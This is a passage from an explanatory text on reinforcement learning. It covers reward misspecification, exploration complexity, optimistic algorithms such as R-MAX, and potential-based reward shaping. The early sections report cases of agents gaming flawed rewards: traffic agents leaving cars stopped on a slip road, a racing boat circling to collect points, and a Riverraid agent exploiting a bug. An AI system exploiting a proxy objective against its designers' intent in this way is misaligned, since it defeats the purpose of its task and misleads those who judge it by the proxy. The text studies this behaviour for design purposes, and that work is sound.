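Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea by writing nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each one they defined a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. In five of the nine cases, agents with larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour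 changed abruptly at a certain network size.

The clearest example is a traffic task in which the agent controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed, which seems almost equivalent. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the motorway slightly, while larger ones left their cars stopped on the slip road.

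A made-up example shows why stopping can earn a higher reward than merging. Suppose twenty cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the waiting car stops and the other twenty continue at 30, the average is 600 ÷ 21 = 28.6. The stopped car never reaches its destination, but the reward doesn't include journey time.

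This is a problem for trial-and-error design. An engineer who tested the speed reward with a small network would have seen cars merging smoothly and approved it. The flaw appeared only with a larger network, even though the reward had not changed. Pan and colleagues also varied other factors that make a learner stronger. In Riverraid, for example, longer training on one flawed reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

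Pan and colleagues wrote the flaws on purpose, so their experiments show that the effect exists but not how common it is. Four of the nine flaws did no harm at any size. The traffic reward was more than "slightly wrong", because it was negatively correlated with the true reward in the runs they sampled, the only such case among the four simulations. But elsewhere reward hacking occurred despite a strong positive correlation, so a designer can't rule it out by checking that the two rewards rise and fall together.

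OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get nothing directly for moving round the course. DeepMind (2020) recounts that the boat went in circles, hitting the same green blocks over and over.

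Pan and colleagues came across another case by accident. In one version of Riverraid, they rewarded the agent for keeping its plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so the plane survived without needing to shoot.

The two cases call for different precautions. Calculating the return for a boat that circles would have revealed the flaw in the CoastRunners reward before training. Similar calculations for Riverraid would not have revealed a software bug, so the designer had to watch the agent play.

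### Can a reward be impossible to hack?

It would help to know in advance that a reward is safe to optimise, however strong the learner becomes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a guarantee would require. They call the reward the designer writes the proxy. Proxy and true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

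J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

J is the expected return. A learner that moves from policy π to policy π′ improves on the proxy but gets worse at what the designer wanted. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, at least if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To increase its proxy reward, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the most it can lose by doing so is the kitchen, which is worth no more than the room it gains.

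That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days out of ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. A learner that switched from the second routine to the first would gain 0.1 on the proxy and lose 0.9 in true value.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This remains true even if we consider only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy. For a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random, some unhackable proxy always exists that differs from the true reward and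 still distinguishes between policies. But the designer would need to know the true reward to check a particular proxy, and would then have little need for one.

So almost every handwritten reward is hackable in this sense, and the label is less alarming than it sounds. One bad pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if no learner would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and wrote in 2022 that taking care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice.

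*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and defines hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a worse result than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition. Suppose the cleaning robot's reference policy is the kitchen-and-attic routine, which has a true value of 1.9. A robot that fully optimises the forgetful proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2. This is slightly better for the household, so it isn't hacking under the looser test, although the proxy is hackable under the stricter definition.

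### What patient tuning achieves

Engineers who work on real systems could reply that these studies observe designers too early, because in practice designers spend months watching the agent and correcting the reward until the agent behaves well enough to deploy. The critical studies themselves contain evidence for this view. The default Lunar Lander reward, which no participant in the 2026 study had time to rediscover by training agents, led to a successful landing every time. Knox and colleagues also suggest that they found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers because trial and error had already removed them.

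The racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 is a more demanding example. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) trained agents in it on a default reward with hand-set weights, including 1.0 for progress along the track and 0.5 each for overtaking and collisions. They tested the agents in 552 different cars on a 13.6-kilometre circuit. By ordinary standards, the reward worked. The fastest laps averaged 276.0 seconds, about 1% quicker than the game's built-in drivers in the same cars, and the agents failed to complete a lap in only about five of the cars.

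The default reward was still some way from the best available. The researchers fitted the progress weight to 1,429 comparisons between faster and slower laps, which raised it from 1.0 to 7.0. With that one change, laps averaged 270.7 seconds and the number of cars with incomplete laps fell to about one. The comparison is a little unfair, since the default weights also have to work in races against other cars, where speed isn't everything. But when an agent already beats the built-in drivers, its designers have no obvious reason to look for another five seconds.

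Designers can therefore tune away the faults they notice in the learner they are testing, but the same reward may still fail with a different learner. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward. One states the task and stays fixed. The other is a training aid that the designer may adjust as freely as the learning rate. When switching to a new algorithm or a larger network, the designer can retune the training reward and use the fixed one to check whether the agent has become better at the task or only at collecting the training reward.

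## How fast does the search grow as a task gets more complex?

A designer who gives the agent a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else avoids most of the mistakes described in the previous section, but the agent then has to find success without intermediate rewards to guide it. How long this takes depends on the number of possibilities, which can grow because the task has more states or because it requires longer sequences of actions.

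### Counting states

The number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. The grid robot that might carry a key had 25 × 2 = 50 states, and adding a door that may be open or shut would make 100. Forty yes/no variables, such as 40 light switches, make 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 steps a second, an agent would need about 35 years to visit each state once. A forty-first switch would double that to about 70 years.

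This is Bellman's curse of dimensionality. Bellman was writing about planning with known rules, where a computer still has to calculate a value for every state. A learner doesn't know the rules, so it also has to visit the states. It then has to store the results. With four actions, a table of Q-values for the 40 switches has 4.4 trillion entries and takes up about 35 terabytes at eight bytes per entry.

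Continuous variables are worse, because a position or a speed has infinitely many values. To use a table, the designer has to divide each range into cells. The robot that paddles a ball on a string has 20 such variables, so dividing each into ten cells gives 10²⁰ states. Visiting each state once at the same speed would take about three billion years. Ten cells are also very coarse, since each would cover 18 degrees of a joint that turns through 180. Halving the width of the cells would multiply the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million.

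Extra agents multiply the actions as well as the states. One robot on the 25-cell grid has 25 × 4 = 100 pairs of a state and an action. Two robots have 625 joint states and 16 joint actions, which make 10,000 pairs, and five robots have ten billion. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) give this exponential growth as a reason why learning from limited experience is harder with several agents, in their survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A single robot with many joints has a similar problem. If each of seven joints can turn left, turn right or hold still, the arm has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions in every state.

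These counts are upper limits. If two robots can't share a cell, they have 600 joint states instead of 625, and switches that always flip together count as one. But a designer rarely knows in advance how many combinations the agent will reach.

### Counting action sequences

Longer tasks have more action sequences but not necessarily more states. On the five-by-five grid, there are 65,536 sequences of eight moves and 1.1 trillion sequences of twenty moves, while the number of cells stays at 25. The sequences outnumber the cells because many of them end in the same place. For example, "up, right" and "right, up" lead to the same cell, and the robot's prospects from there are the same either way.

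The number of states can also grow while the number of action sequences stays the same. For example, if the robot can see a lamp that switches on and off by itself, the number of states doubles to 50.

People often use the phrase "exponential search space" for both of these kinds of growth, but a learner that recognises states can avoid one of them.

### The combination lock

Suppose a lock requires 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. Only one sequence opens it, for a reward of 1. Any wrong choice leads to a dead end, where the agent stays until the episode is over. The agent can act in only 21 states, the 20 positions and the dead end.

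An agent that chooses at random opens the lock with probability 1/4²⁰ per episode, so it needs about 1.1 trillion episodes on average. At 1,000 steps a second, that would take roughly 700 years.

If the agent can see which position it has reached and remembers what it has tried there, it never has to repeat a choice that led to the dead end. Each failed episode rules out one wrong choice, and there are only 20 × 3 = 60 of them, so the lock opens by the 61st episode. That takes at most 1,220 steps, or just over a second.

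A general formula gives a slightly higher limit. If the outcome of every action is fixed, a systematic learner needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the horizon. For this lock, the limit is 21 × 4 × 20 = 1,680 steps.

| Length of lock | Random play: average episodes | Learner with a memory: most episodes | S × A × T, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
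| 5 | 1,024 | 16 | 120 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 31 | 440 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 61 | 1,680 |
| 40 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 121 | 6,560 |

Doubling the length of the lock squares the number of episodes random play needs, but only about doubles the number the learner with a memory needs.

Random exploration works better on the grid than in the lock. A robot that moves at random reaches the far corner of the five-by-five grid after about 107 steps on average. A ten-by-ten grid has four times as many cells, and the robot needs about 600 steps, less than six times as many. A wrong move on the grid sets the robot back a step or two instead of erasing all its progress, as a wrong choice in the lock does. Random exploration becomes exponentially slow when a task requires many correct actions in a row and mistakes undo the earlier ones.

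This matters in practice because most deployed systems explore at random. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) reported that essentially all the standard algorithms in practical use relied on simple randomisation or variants of it. One common method, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best on most steps and a random one on the rest.

### When nothing can beat trying every sequence

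The learner with a memory did well because the state recorded its progress. A login page that checks a 20-character password only at the end gives no information about progress, so an attempt with 19 correct characters gets the same response as one with none.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, worked out how bad this can get. They considered tasks that always begin in the same state and in which every action has a fixed outcome. They measured the number of steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of returning the best policy. Their theorem has two halves, in which ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

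- One algorithm solves every such task within T × ⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ steps.
- For any algorithm, there is a task that takes it at least T × (⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1) steps.

If a task has T steps and A possible actions at each step, there are Aᵀ action sequences. A simple search algorithm shuffles them, tries half and returns the best. An agent can't do much better when it faces one of Aᵀ possible locks that differ only in their combination, because a failed attempt rules out one lock and reveals nothing about the others. With 20 steps and four actions, trying half the sequences takes about 11 trillion steps.

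With the same numbers of steps and actions, the limit for the combination lock was 1,680 steps. The two results are compatible because the proof uses tasks in which every action sequence leads to a different state. Such a task has about 1.5 trillion states at this size, and S × A × T is even larger than the number of steps needed to try half the sequences. A systematic learner's search can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon only if the number of states does too.

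The theorem describes the hardest task of a given size, which may be much harder than a typical one. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵ training steps. Laidlaw and colleagues found that two standard algorithms that explore at random solved this task in under 1.5 million.

### How optimism makes the search systematic

A learner in a large environment needs a rule that sends it to the places it hasn't tried. A well-known rule is to assume that anything unfamiliar is wonderful. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, turned this into an algorithm with a guarantee. R-MAX keeps a model of the environment, which is a table of the reward and the next state for every pair of a state and an action. It works as follows:

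1. Mark every pair as unknown. In the model, an unknown pair pays the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that goes on paying it forever.
2. Calculate the best plan according to the model, and follow it.
3. Record what happens. Once the agent has tried a pair often enough, mark it as known and replace the imaginary outcome with the observed one.
4. Calculate a new plan and continue.

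In the combination lock, one try of each pair is enough because the outcomes never vary. Before the first episode, all 84 pairs look perfect. Suppose the agent picks action 1 and lands in the dead end. It hasn't tried the four actions there either, so it tries them and finds that they give no reward and lead nowhere. Its model now gives the dead end a value of zero, so in the next episode action 1 looks worthless. The other three still look perfect, and the agent picks one of those. It works its way along the lock like this, even though it has never received a reward.

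If a Q-learner's estimates all start at zero, every action in every state keeps an estimated value of zero until the first success, so the learner has no reason to prefer actions it hasn't tried.

The guarantee holds because the model's estimate of what a plan will earn is never too low. If the agent's chosen plan stays within known pairs, its estimate is exact. No other plan can earn more, because the agent chose the plan with the highest estimate. If the plan doesn't stay within known pairs, it leads the agent to try an unknown one, and that pair becomes known. Each episode is therefore either optimal or reduces the number of unknown pairs. There are S × A pairs, so at most S × A episodes can be suboptimal. Each lasts T steps, which gives the limit of S × A × T.

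Laidlaw and colleagues prove this limit for tasks with fixed outcomes. The agent must know the highest possible reward, recognise every state, and be able to calculate the best plan for any model.

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) had already proved a similar guarantee for an algorithm called E³, which explicitly decides when to explore and when to exploit. An R-MAX agent doesn't make that decision and often has no way to determine whether it is exploring or exploiting. The 1996 survey by Kaelbling and colleagues had already listed optimism under "Ad-Hoc Techniques", and Brafman and Tennenholtz saw their proof as its formal justification.

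Optimism is only safe if the agent can recover from what it tries. An optimistic car that had never left the road would drive off it to see what happens. The agent from inverse reward design does the opposite and avoids unfamiliar terrain in case it is lava, so it can't use R-MAX without giving up that caution. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore describe their results as mainly interesting for environments where every state can be reached from every other. The lock has a dead end, but the agent can recover from it because it returns to the start after every episode.

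### Optimism in degrees

R-MAX treats a pair as either unknown or known. A finer method adds a margin to each estimate and shrinks it as evidence comes in. For a single choice between actions, Hao and colleagues give the rule as picking the action with the highest

Q(a) + √(−ln k / 2N(a))

Q(a) is the average reward from action a so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried it, and k is a constant. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and k is 0.05. Action A has averaged 0.5 over 100 tries, so its score is 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62. Action B has averaged 0.4 over four tries, so its score is 0.4 + 0.61 = 1.01, and the agent picks B. If B still averages 0.4 after 50 tries, its score has dropped to 0.57, below A's, and the agent goes back to A. An ε-greedy agent would keep trying B at the same rate forever.

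*Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Brunskill, 2019) shows how much random actions slow an agent down, even when it has a good idea of where to go. The experiment uses a chain of 40 states, with the start in the middle and the goal at the left end. Moving left or right works normally, but moving up or down sends the agent back to the middle. An agent that always moved at random would need hundreds of billions of steps on average to reach the goal.

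They compared three learners, all using exact tables. The fastest was MBIE, a systematic method that plans with optimistic margins of this kind. A version of Q-learning received the same bonuses for rarely tried actions but also took occasional random ones. It needed much longer because the random actions often sent it back to the middle. Suppose such an agent already knows the way and acts at random on one step in ten. Half of those random actions are up or down, so it gets through 20 steps without being sent back only about 36% of the time. The third learner, which Guo and Brunskill designed, first travelled to a state it knew little about and took a random action only on arrival. It also learned much faster than the Q-learner.

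### What randomness in the environment costs

When the same action can have different results, one try is no longer enough, and the agent has to estimate probabilities. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-MAX still gets within 2ε of the best possible average reward in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the mixing time. The mixing time is roughly how long a policy takes to reach its long-run average reward. "Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of these quantities, such as a square or a cube, and not exponentially.

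A polynomial bound can still be huge. To make its estimates reliable, the original R-MAX tries each pair at least (4 × S × T × R_max / ε)³ times, where T is the mixing time and R_max the highest reward. For an environment with 21 states, a mixing time of 20, a maximum reward of 1 and ε at 0.01, this is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ tries per pair. The theorem was important because it ruled out exponential growth, but it does not estimate training time.

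Later work found out how much experience is really necessary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, study episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm, another optimistic one that builds a model, finds a policy within ε of the best return after about

S × A × H³ / ε² episodes

The formula ignores constants and logarithmic factors. It matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest environment of each size. Doubling the number of states doubles the data needed, doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four.

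The same result can also be stated in terms of regret, the total return the agent loses over K episodes by not yet following the best policy. The regret is at most about the smaller of √(S × A × H³ × K) and H × K. The second bound is trivial, since an agent can't lose more than H in an episode. The first grows only with the square root of K, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves each time K quadruples.

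An earlier optimistic algorithm, UCBVI, reached this rate only after about S³ × A × H³ episodes. For an environment the size of the 20-step lock, that is about 300 million episodes, and doubling the number of states multiplies that number by eight. Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement, so their guarantee holds from the first episode.

For the same environment and an error of 0.1, their formula gives about 67 million episodes, while the learner with a memory needed at most 61. The formula's result is so much higher because it has to cover environments where outcomes are random and rewards can arrive at every step. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the amount of randomness. When there is almost none, the regret levels off at around S × A × H², or about 34,000 for the lock, however long the agent continues.

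### From the horizon to the number of variables

With systematic exploration, the number of episodes therefore grows as a modest power of the horizon instead of exponentially. It is still proportional to the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With the 40 light switches in place of the 21 states, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ episodes, and each additional switch doubles this. An algorithm can be efficient in the theoretical sense, which is relative to the number of states, and still be useless for a task with a few dozen variables.

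*Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of theoretical results, includes a planning method from 1999 that needs a simulator it can query freely. The amount of work it requires grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead but doesn't depend on the number of states. It therefore suits tasks with a vast number of states and only a few steps to look ahead, while R-MAX suits long tasks with few states, but neither helps with a task that is long and has many variables.

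Some of the extra searching comes from the table itself. A table treats every state as a separate case, even when two states differ only in something irrelevant. Adding ten flickering lamps next to the combination lock increases its 21 states to 21,504. A person would ignore the lamps after a few tries, but R-MAX has to learn the first position again for each of the 1,024 lamp patterns, because nothing in its table connects them.

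The lower bound applies to learners without such connections to rely on. If the designer tells the agent that each of the 40 switches responds only to its own button, the agent can learn 40 small tables instead of one with trillions of entries. According to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an agent can explore efficiently when it knows how the environment breaks down into parts, but calculating a good plan remains very hard. The usual way to find connections that nobody has specified is to use learned functions that generalise across states, such as neural networks.

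Some of the repairs to reward functions described earlier also enlarge the space the agent has to search, because they make the reward depend on more of the past. A designer who wants to punish a second spill more than the first has to add the number of spills to the state. Counting from zero to nine multiplies the number of states by ten, and the worst-case amount of exploration grows by the same factor.

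### Exploring without a reward

Jin and colleagues separated this cost from the reward, which helps show whether a better reward would let the agent avoid it. In their setting, an agent first explores an environment without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an opponent may have chosen to be as awkward as possible, and has to calculate a nearly optimal policy from the data it has already collected.

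For each state and each step of the episode, their algorithm makes up a reward function that gives 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. A standard optimistic algorithm then learns a policy for getting there. The agent repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it for an episode and records the transitions. It can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they have little effect on any policy's return.

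This takes roughly H⁵ × S² × A / ε² episodes when ε is small. Jin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method with the same guarantee needs about S² × A × H² / ε² episodes. Both formulas square the number of states, S, so preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes as learning with a single known reward.

The extra factor appears because the agent doesn't know in advance which details will matter. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 rooms at random. With one known reward, the agent only needs to estimate a single number, the average value of the room it ends up in. If the reward may later favour any 500 of the rooms, the agent needs to estimate 1,000 numbers, the probability of reaching each room.

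Discovering the rewards by acting, by contrast, adds little to the experience an agent needs. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent that has visited every important state-action pair often enough to learn where it leads has also seen enough to learn what reward it gives. Their lower bound applies only to an agent that has to be ready for any reward. An agent learning from one particular reward may be able to leave most of the environment unexplored if that reward leads it in the right direction.

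A practical reason to study this setting is that designers usually revise their rewards by trial and error. Each revision normally means training again on new data, whereas a reward-free dataset can be reused for every later version. Which approach needs less data depends on the number of revisions. For the game with monsters and a repair station, which has 250 states, the extra factor of S means that a designer would have to try about 250 rewards before the single large dataset required less data than collecting a new one each time.

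## How does the choice of reward change the amount of exploration needed?

A good reward can let an agent leave most of its environment unexplored, but even a reward that gives no hint of where the goal is can shorten the search. In 1991, Steven Whitehead showed that Q-learning can take exponentially many steps to find a goal if its estimates start at zero and the only reward comes on arrival. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a fixed penalty for every action limits the search to a polynomial number of steps. Keeping the original reward but starting with higher estimates has the same effect.

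### A penalty for every step

In a version of an example from Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map*, ten rooms are arranged in a row. Each room has a door to the next room and a one-way door to every earlier room. The agent starts in room 1 and has to reach room 10.

With a reward of 1 in room 10 and estimates that start at zero, the agent picks doors at random until it first reaches room 10, because no estimate changes before then. In room 9, only one of nine doors leads forward, and the others send the agent back by up to eight rooms. The agent needs about 703,000 moves on average to reach room 10. With twenty rooms, the average is about 2 × 10¹⁷ moves.

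Now suppose that every move gives a reward of −1 and the agent always takes the door with the highest estimate. There is no discounting, and each update replaces the old estimate with −1 plus the best estimate in the next room. The first moves might go like this:

1. Room 1 has a single door, to room 2. The agent takes it, and its estimate becomes −1 + 0 = −1.
2. Both doors in room 2 have an estimate of 0. The agent happens to take the one back to room 1, and its estimate becomes −1 + (−1) = −2.
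3. The agent returns to room 2. The door back now has an estimate of −2 and the door forward still has 0, so the agent goes forward.

The penalty lowers the agent's estimate for each door it uses, so doors it hasn't tried look better. When every move gives a reward of -1, no door can be worth 0, so a starting estimate of 0 is too optimistic. R-MAX uses the same kind of optimism to explore. An agent with the original reward gets the same effect if its estimates start at 1, the most it can receive for reaching the goal. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, proved that both agents make the same choices until they reach the goal, provided they break ties the same way.

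In any environment with n states where every action has a fixed outcome and the agent can get from any state to any other, both agents reach the goal within a number of steps proportional to n³. No agent that starts without a map can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor. In the row of rooms, an unlucky agent needs at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, which is 165 for ten rooms and 1,330 for twenty.

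Experimenters had reported good results with Q-learning, which seemed to contradict Whitehead's theorem. The choice of reward and starting estimates partly explains the difference. Koenig also points out that the usual test problems, such as grid worlds and sliding-tile puzzles, are easy even for inefficient methods because the agent can undo each move, so a mistake adds few steps.

Even with this improvement, the search is polynomial only in the number of states, n. The 40 light switches of the previous section have 2⁴⁰ states, so n³ is about 10³⁶. Random outcomes cause a different problem. A run of bad luck can push the estimate for a good action below its true value, and an agent that always follows its highest estimate may then never try that action again. Koenig left the analysis of random environments to future work.

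A step penalty can also change the task. Suppose the goal is eight moves away and a pit two moves away also ends the episode. Falling into the pit returns −2 and reaching the goal returns −8, so the agent learns to jump into the pit. Higher starting estimates avoid this because they don't change the reward.

How high an agent's initial value estimates must be to encourage exploration depends on the reward. *Reward function and initial values*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives a threshold. If every ordinary step gives a reward of r and the discount factor is γ, an agent that never reaches the goal collects a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Initial estimates above this total make untried actions attractive, and estimates equal to it lead to random behaviour. With lower estimates, familiar states look best and the agent tends to keep returning to them. For example, if a walking robot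 receives 0.1 for each step it stays upright and γ is 0.9, the threshold is 1. Starting all estimates at zero, as is common, would then discourage the robot from trying anything new.

### Paying for progress

An agent with a step penalty searches equally in all directions. To shorten the search further, the designer has to give it information about where the goal is. The obvious way is to reward progress toward the goal.

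Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, nine cells from a goal worth 10. The designer adds a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step back, and γ is 0.99. Walking straight to the goal returns

(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁸) + 10 × 0.99⁸ = 8.6 + 9.2, or about 17.9

Walking to and fro forever, one step forward and one step back, returns

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3

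The robot in Knox's example also walked back and forth, but it had no reward for arriving. The robot here has one and still never arrives. Even in the last cell before the goal, entering the goal is worth 11, while stepping back and restarting the loop is worth 49.7. Raising the goal reward to 50 would be just enough to fix this. But if someone later raised γ to 0.999 so that the agent looked further ahead, the loop would be worth about 500 and the problem would return.

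*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a bicycle while riding it to a goal. When the agent received a reward for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The loop pays because the agent keeps what it earned by stepping forward when it steps back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to every move from s to s′:

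γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a hill. The agent earns something by climbing and pays it back when it comes down. On a route through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards make up the discounted sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term, so after T steps only the two ends remain:

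γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the first term is zero. In a run that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as T grows. Either way, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The agent can't choose s₀, so every policy gains or loses the same amount from that state, and the added rewards don't change which policy is best.

In the corridor, the designer might set Φ to minus the number of cells to the goal. The first step forward then adds 0.99 × (−8) + 9 = 1.08, and stepping back from there adds 0.99 × (−9) + 8 = −0.91. After discounting, the added rewards total 9 whether the agent walks to the goal or walks back and forth forever. An agent that reaches the goal also gets the goal reward, worth 9.2 after discounting, so it earns 9.2 more than one that never does, the same difference as without shaping.

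A time limit can stop the added rewards from cancelling. If the episode ends while the agent is still in the corridor, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the agent's position. To prevent this, the designer has to treat the final state as having zero potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any added reward without this form leads to a worse policy in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular environment. The reward of 1 for each forward step does no damage in a corridor where the agent can't turn back, but a designer has to know the transitions to be sure of this.

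Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy even when the designer's original reward is wrong. If the delivery robot's original reward has no penalty for breaking vases, the best policy under the shaped reward breaks just as many. The theorem also covers only the best policy, which an agent may take a very long time to find.

### Safe hints can still be slow

Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learning agents in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. When the second agent updates an estimate, it adds the discounted value of the next state, which includes γΦ(s′), and subtracts its current estimate, which includes Φ(s). Together these terms contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is exactly the shaping reward that the first agent receives. Given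 the same experience, the two agents therefore change their estimates by the same amounts, and under almost any common rule for choosing actions they behave identically.

A potential is therefore a set of starting estimates, and Koenig and Simmons had already shown how much these matter. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can lead to poor learning. The potential used for the corridor, the negative of the distance to the goal, is a bad choice in a maze.

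Suppose the agent enters a dead end three cells from the goal, ignoring walls. Bumping into the wall leaves it in place and adds 0.99 × (−3) + 3 = 0.03 to its reward. Stepping back out adds 0.99 × (−4) + 3 = −0.96. An agent that hasn't yet found the goal and always takes the action with the highest estimated value will bump into the wall forever, even though the theorem guarantees that this isn't the best policy.

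If the designer adds 20 to the potential of every cell except the goal, each bump gives a reward of −0.17 instead. The agent's estimate for bumping falls until leaving looks better, so it moves on. Both versions guide the agent in the same direction and have the same best policy, but the agent's initial estimates are too low in the first and too high in the second.

Matignon and colleagues observed a similar trap in a simulated 20-by-20-cell maze where a mouse looks for cheese. They first set the reward to minus the squared distance to the cheese, again ignoring walls. After a few trials the mouse got worse, because it entered dead ends near the cheese and rarely came out. They then used distance to set the starting estimates, all slightly above their threshold, and kept a plain reward of 1 for the cheese. These estimates also ignored walls, but the mouse learned much faster than without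 the distance information, and the dead ends caused no trouble. Experience gradually replaces starting estimates, whereas a reward for being close continues to apply throughout learning.

### The ideal hint is the solution

The most helpful potential is the optimal value function V*, the return the agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible. With V* as the potential, and fixed outcomes, the total reward for a step is

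r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

With V* as the potential, the shaped reward is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the agent finds out immediately whether it has made a mistake. In the previous section's 20-character password, with four options for each character, the first wrong character in each attempt brings a negative reward. As in the combination lock, this reduces a search that could take trillions of steps to at most 61 attempts.

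To write that potential, though, the designer has to know the password. In general, V* is what the agent was supposed to learn, and anyone who already had it could choose the action with the best result in each state. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) describes methods with the same difficulty, in which an expert starts with an optimal policy and its value function and uses them to design a reward that is both informative and safe. These methods make sense for teaching an agent a task that somebody has already solved. For unsolved tasks, Devidze proposes a method in which the agent works out its own extra rewards during training.

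### What a rough guess can save

Designers of unsolved tasks have at best an approximation to V*. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much one can save. They start from UCBVI, the optimistic algorithm from the previous section, and give it a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of every state. The guess doesn't have to be accurate, but it must satisfy

V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s) for every state s

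for some number β of at least 1. With β at 2, for example, the true value of a state is never more than twice the guess. The algorithm uses the guess in two ways.

The first change is to scale the exploration bonus by Ṽ, a guess at the state's value. Plain UCBVI sets the bonus as if any state could be worth H, the highest return possible in an episode of H steps. The new version makes the bonus roughly proportional to Ṽ/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. States with a low Ṽ get a small bonus, which soon stops attracting the agent.

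The second is to cap the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.8, and Ṽ, the initial guess, is 0.3 for the room on the right. With β at 2, the agent's estimate for the room can't exceed 0.6. Once the agent has tried the door often enough to know where it leads, it stops going there and never has to explore anything reachable only through that room. With β at 3, the cap is 0.9, which is higher than 0.8, so the agent has to explore the room.

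These effects appear in the bound on regret over K episodes. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, it has the form

H × β × Ṽ_max × √(S_remain × A × K) + C × log K

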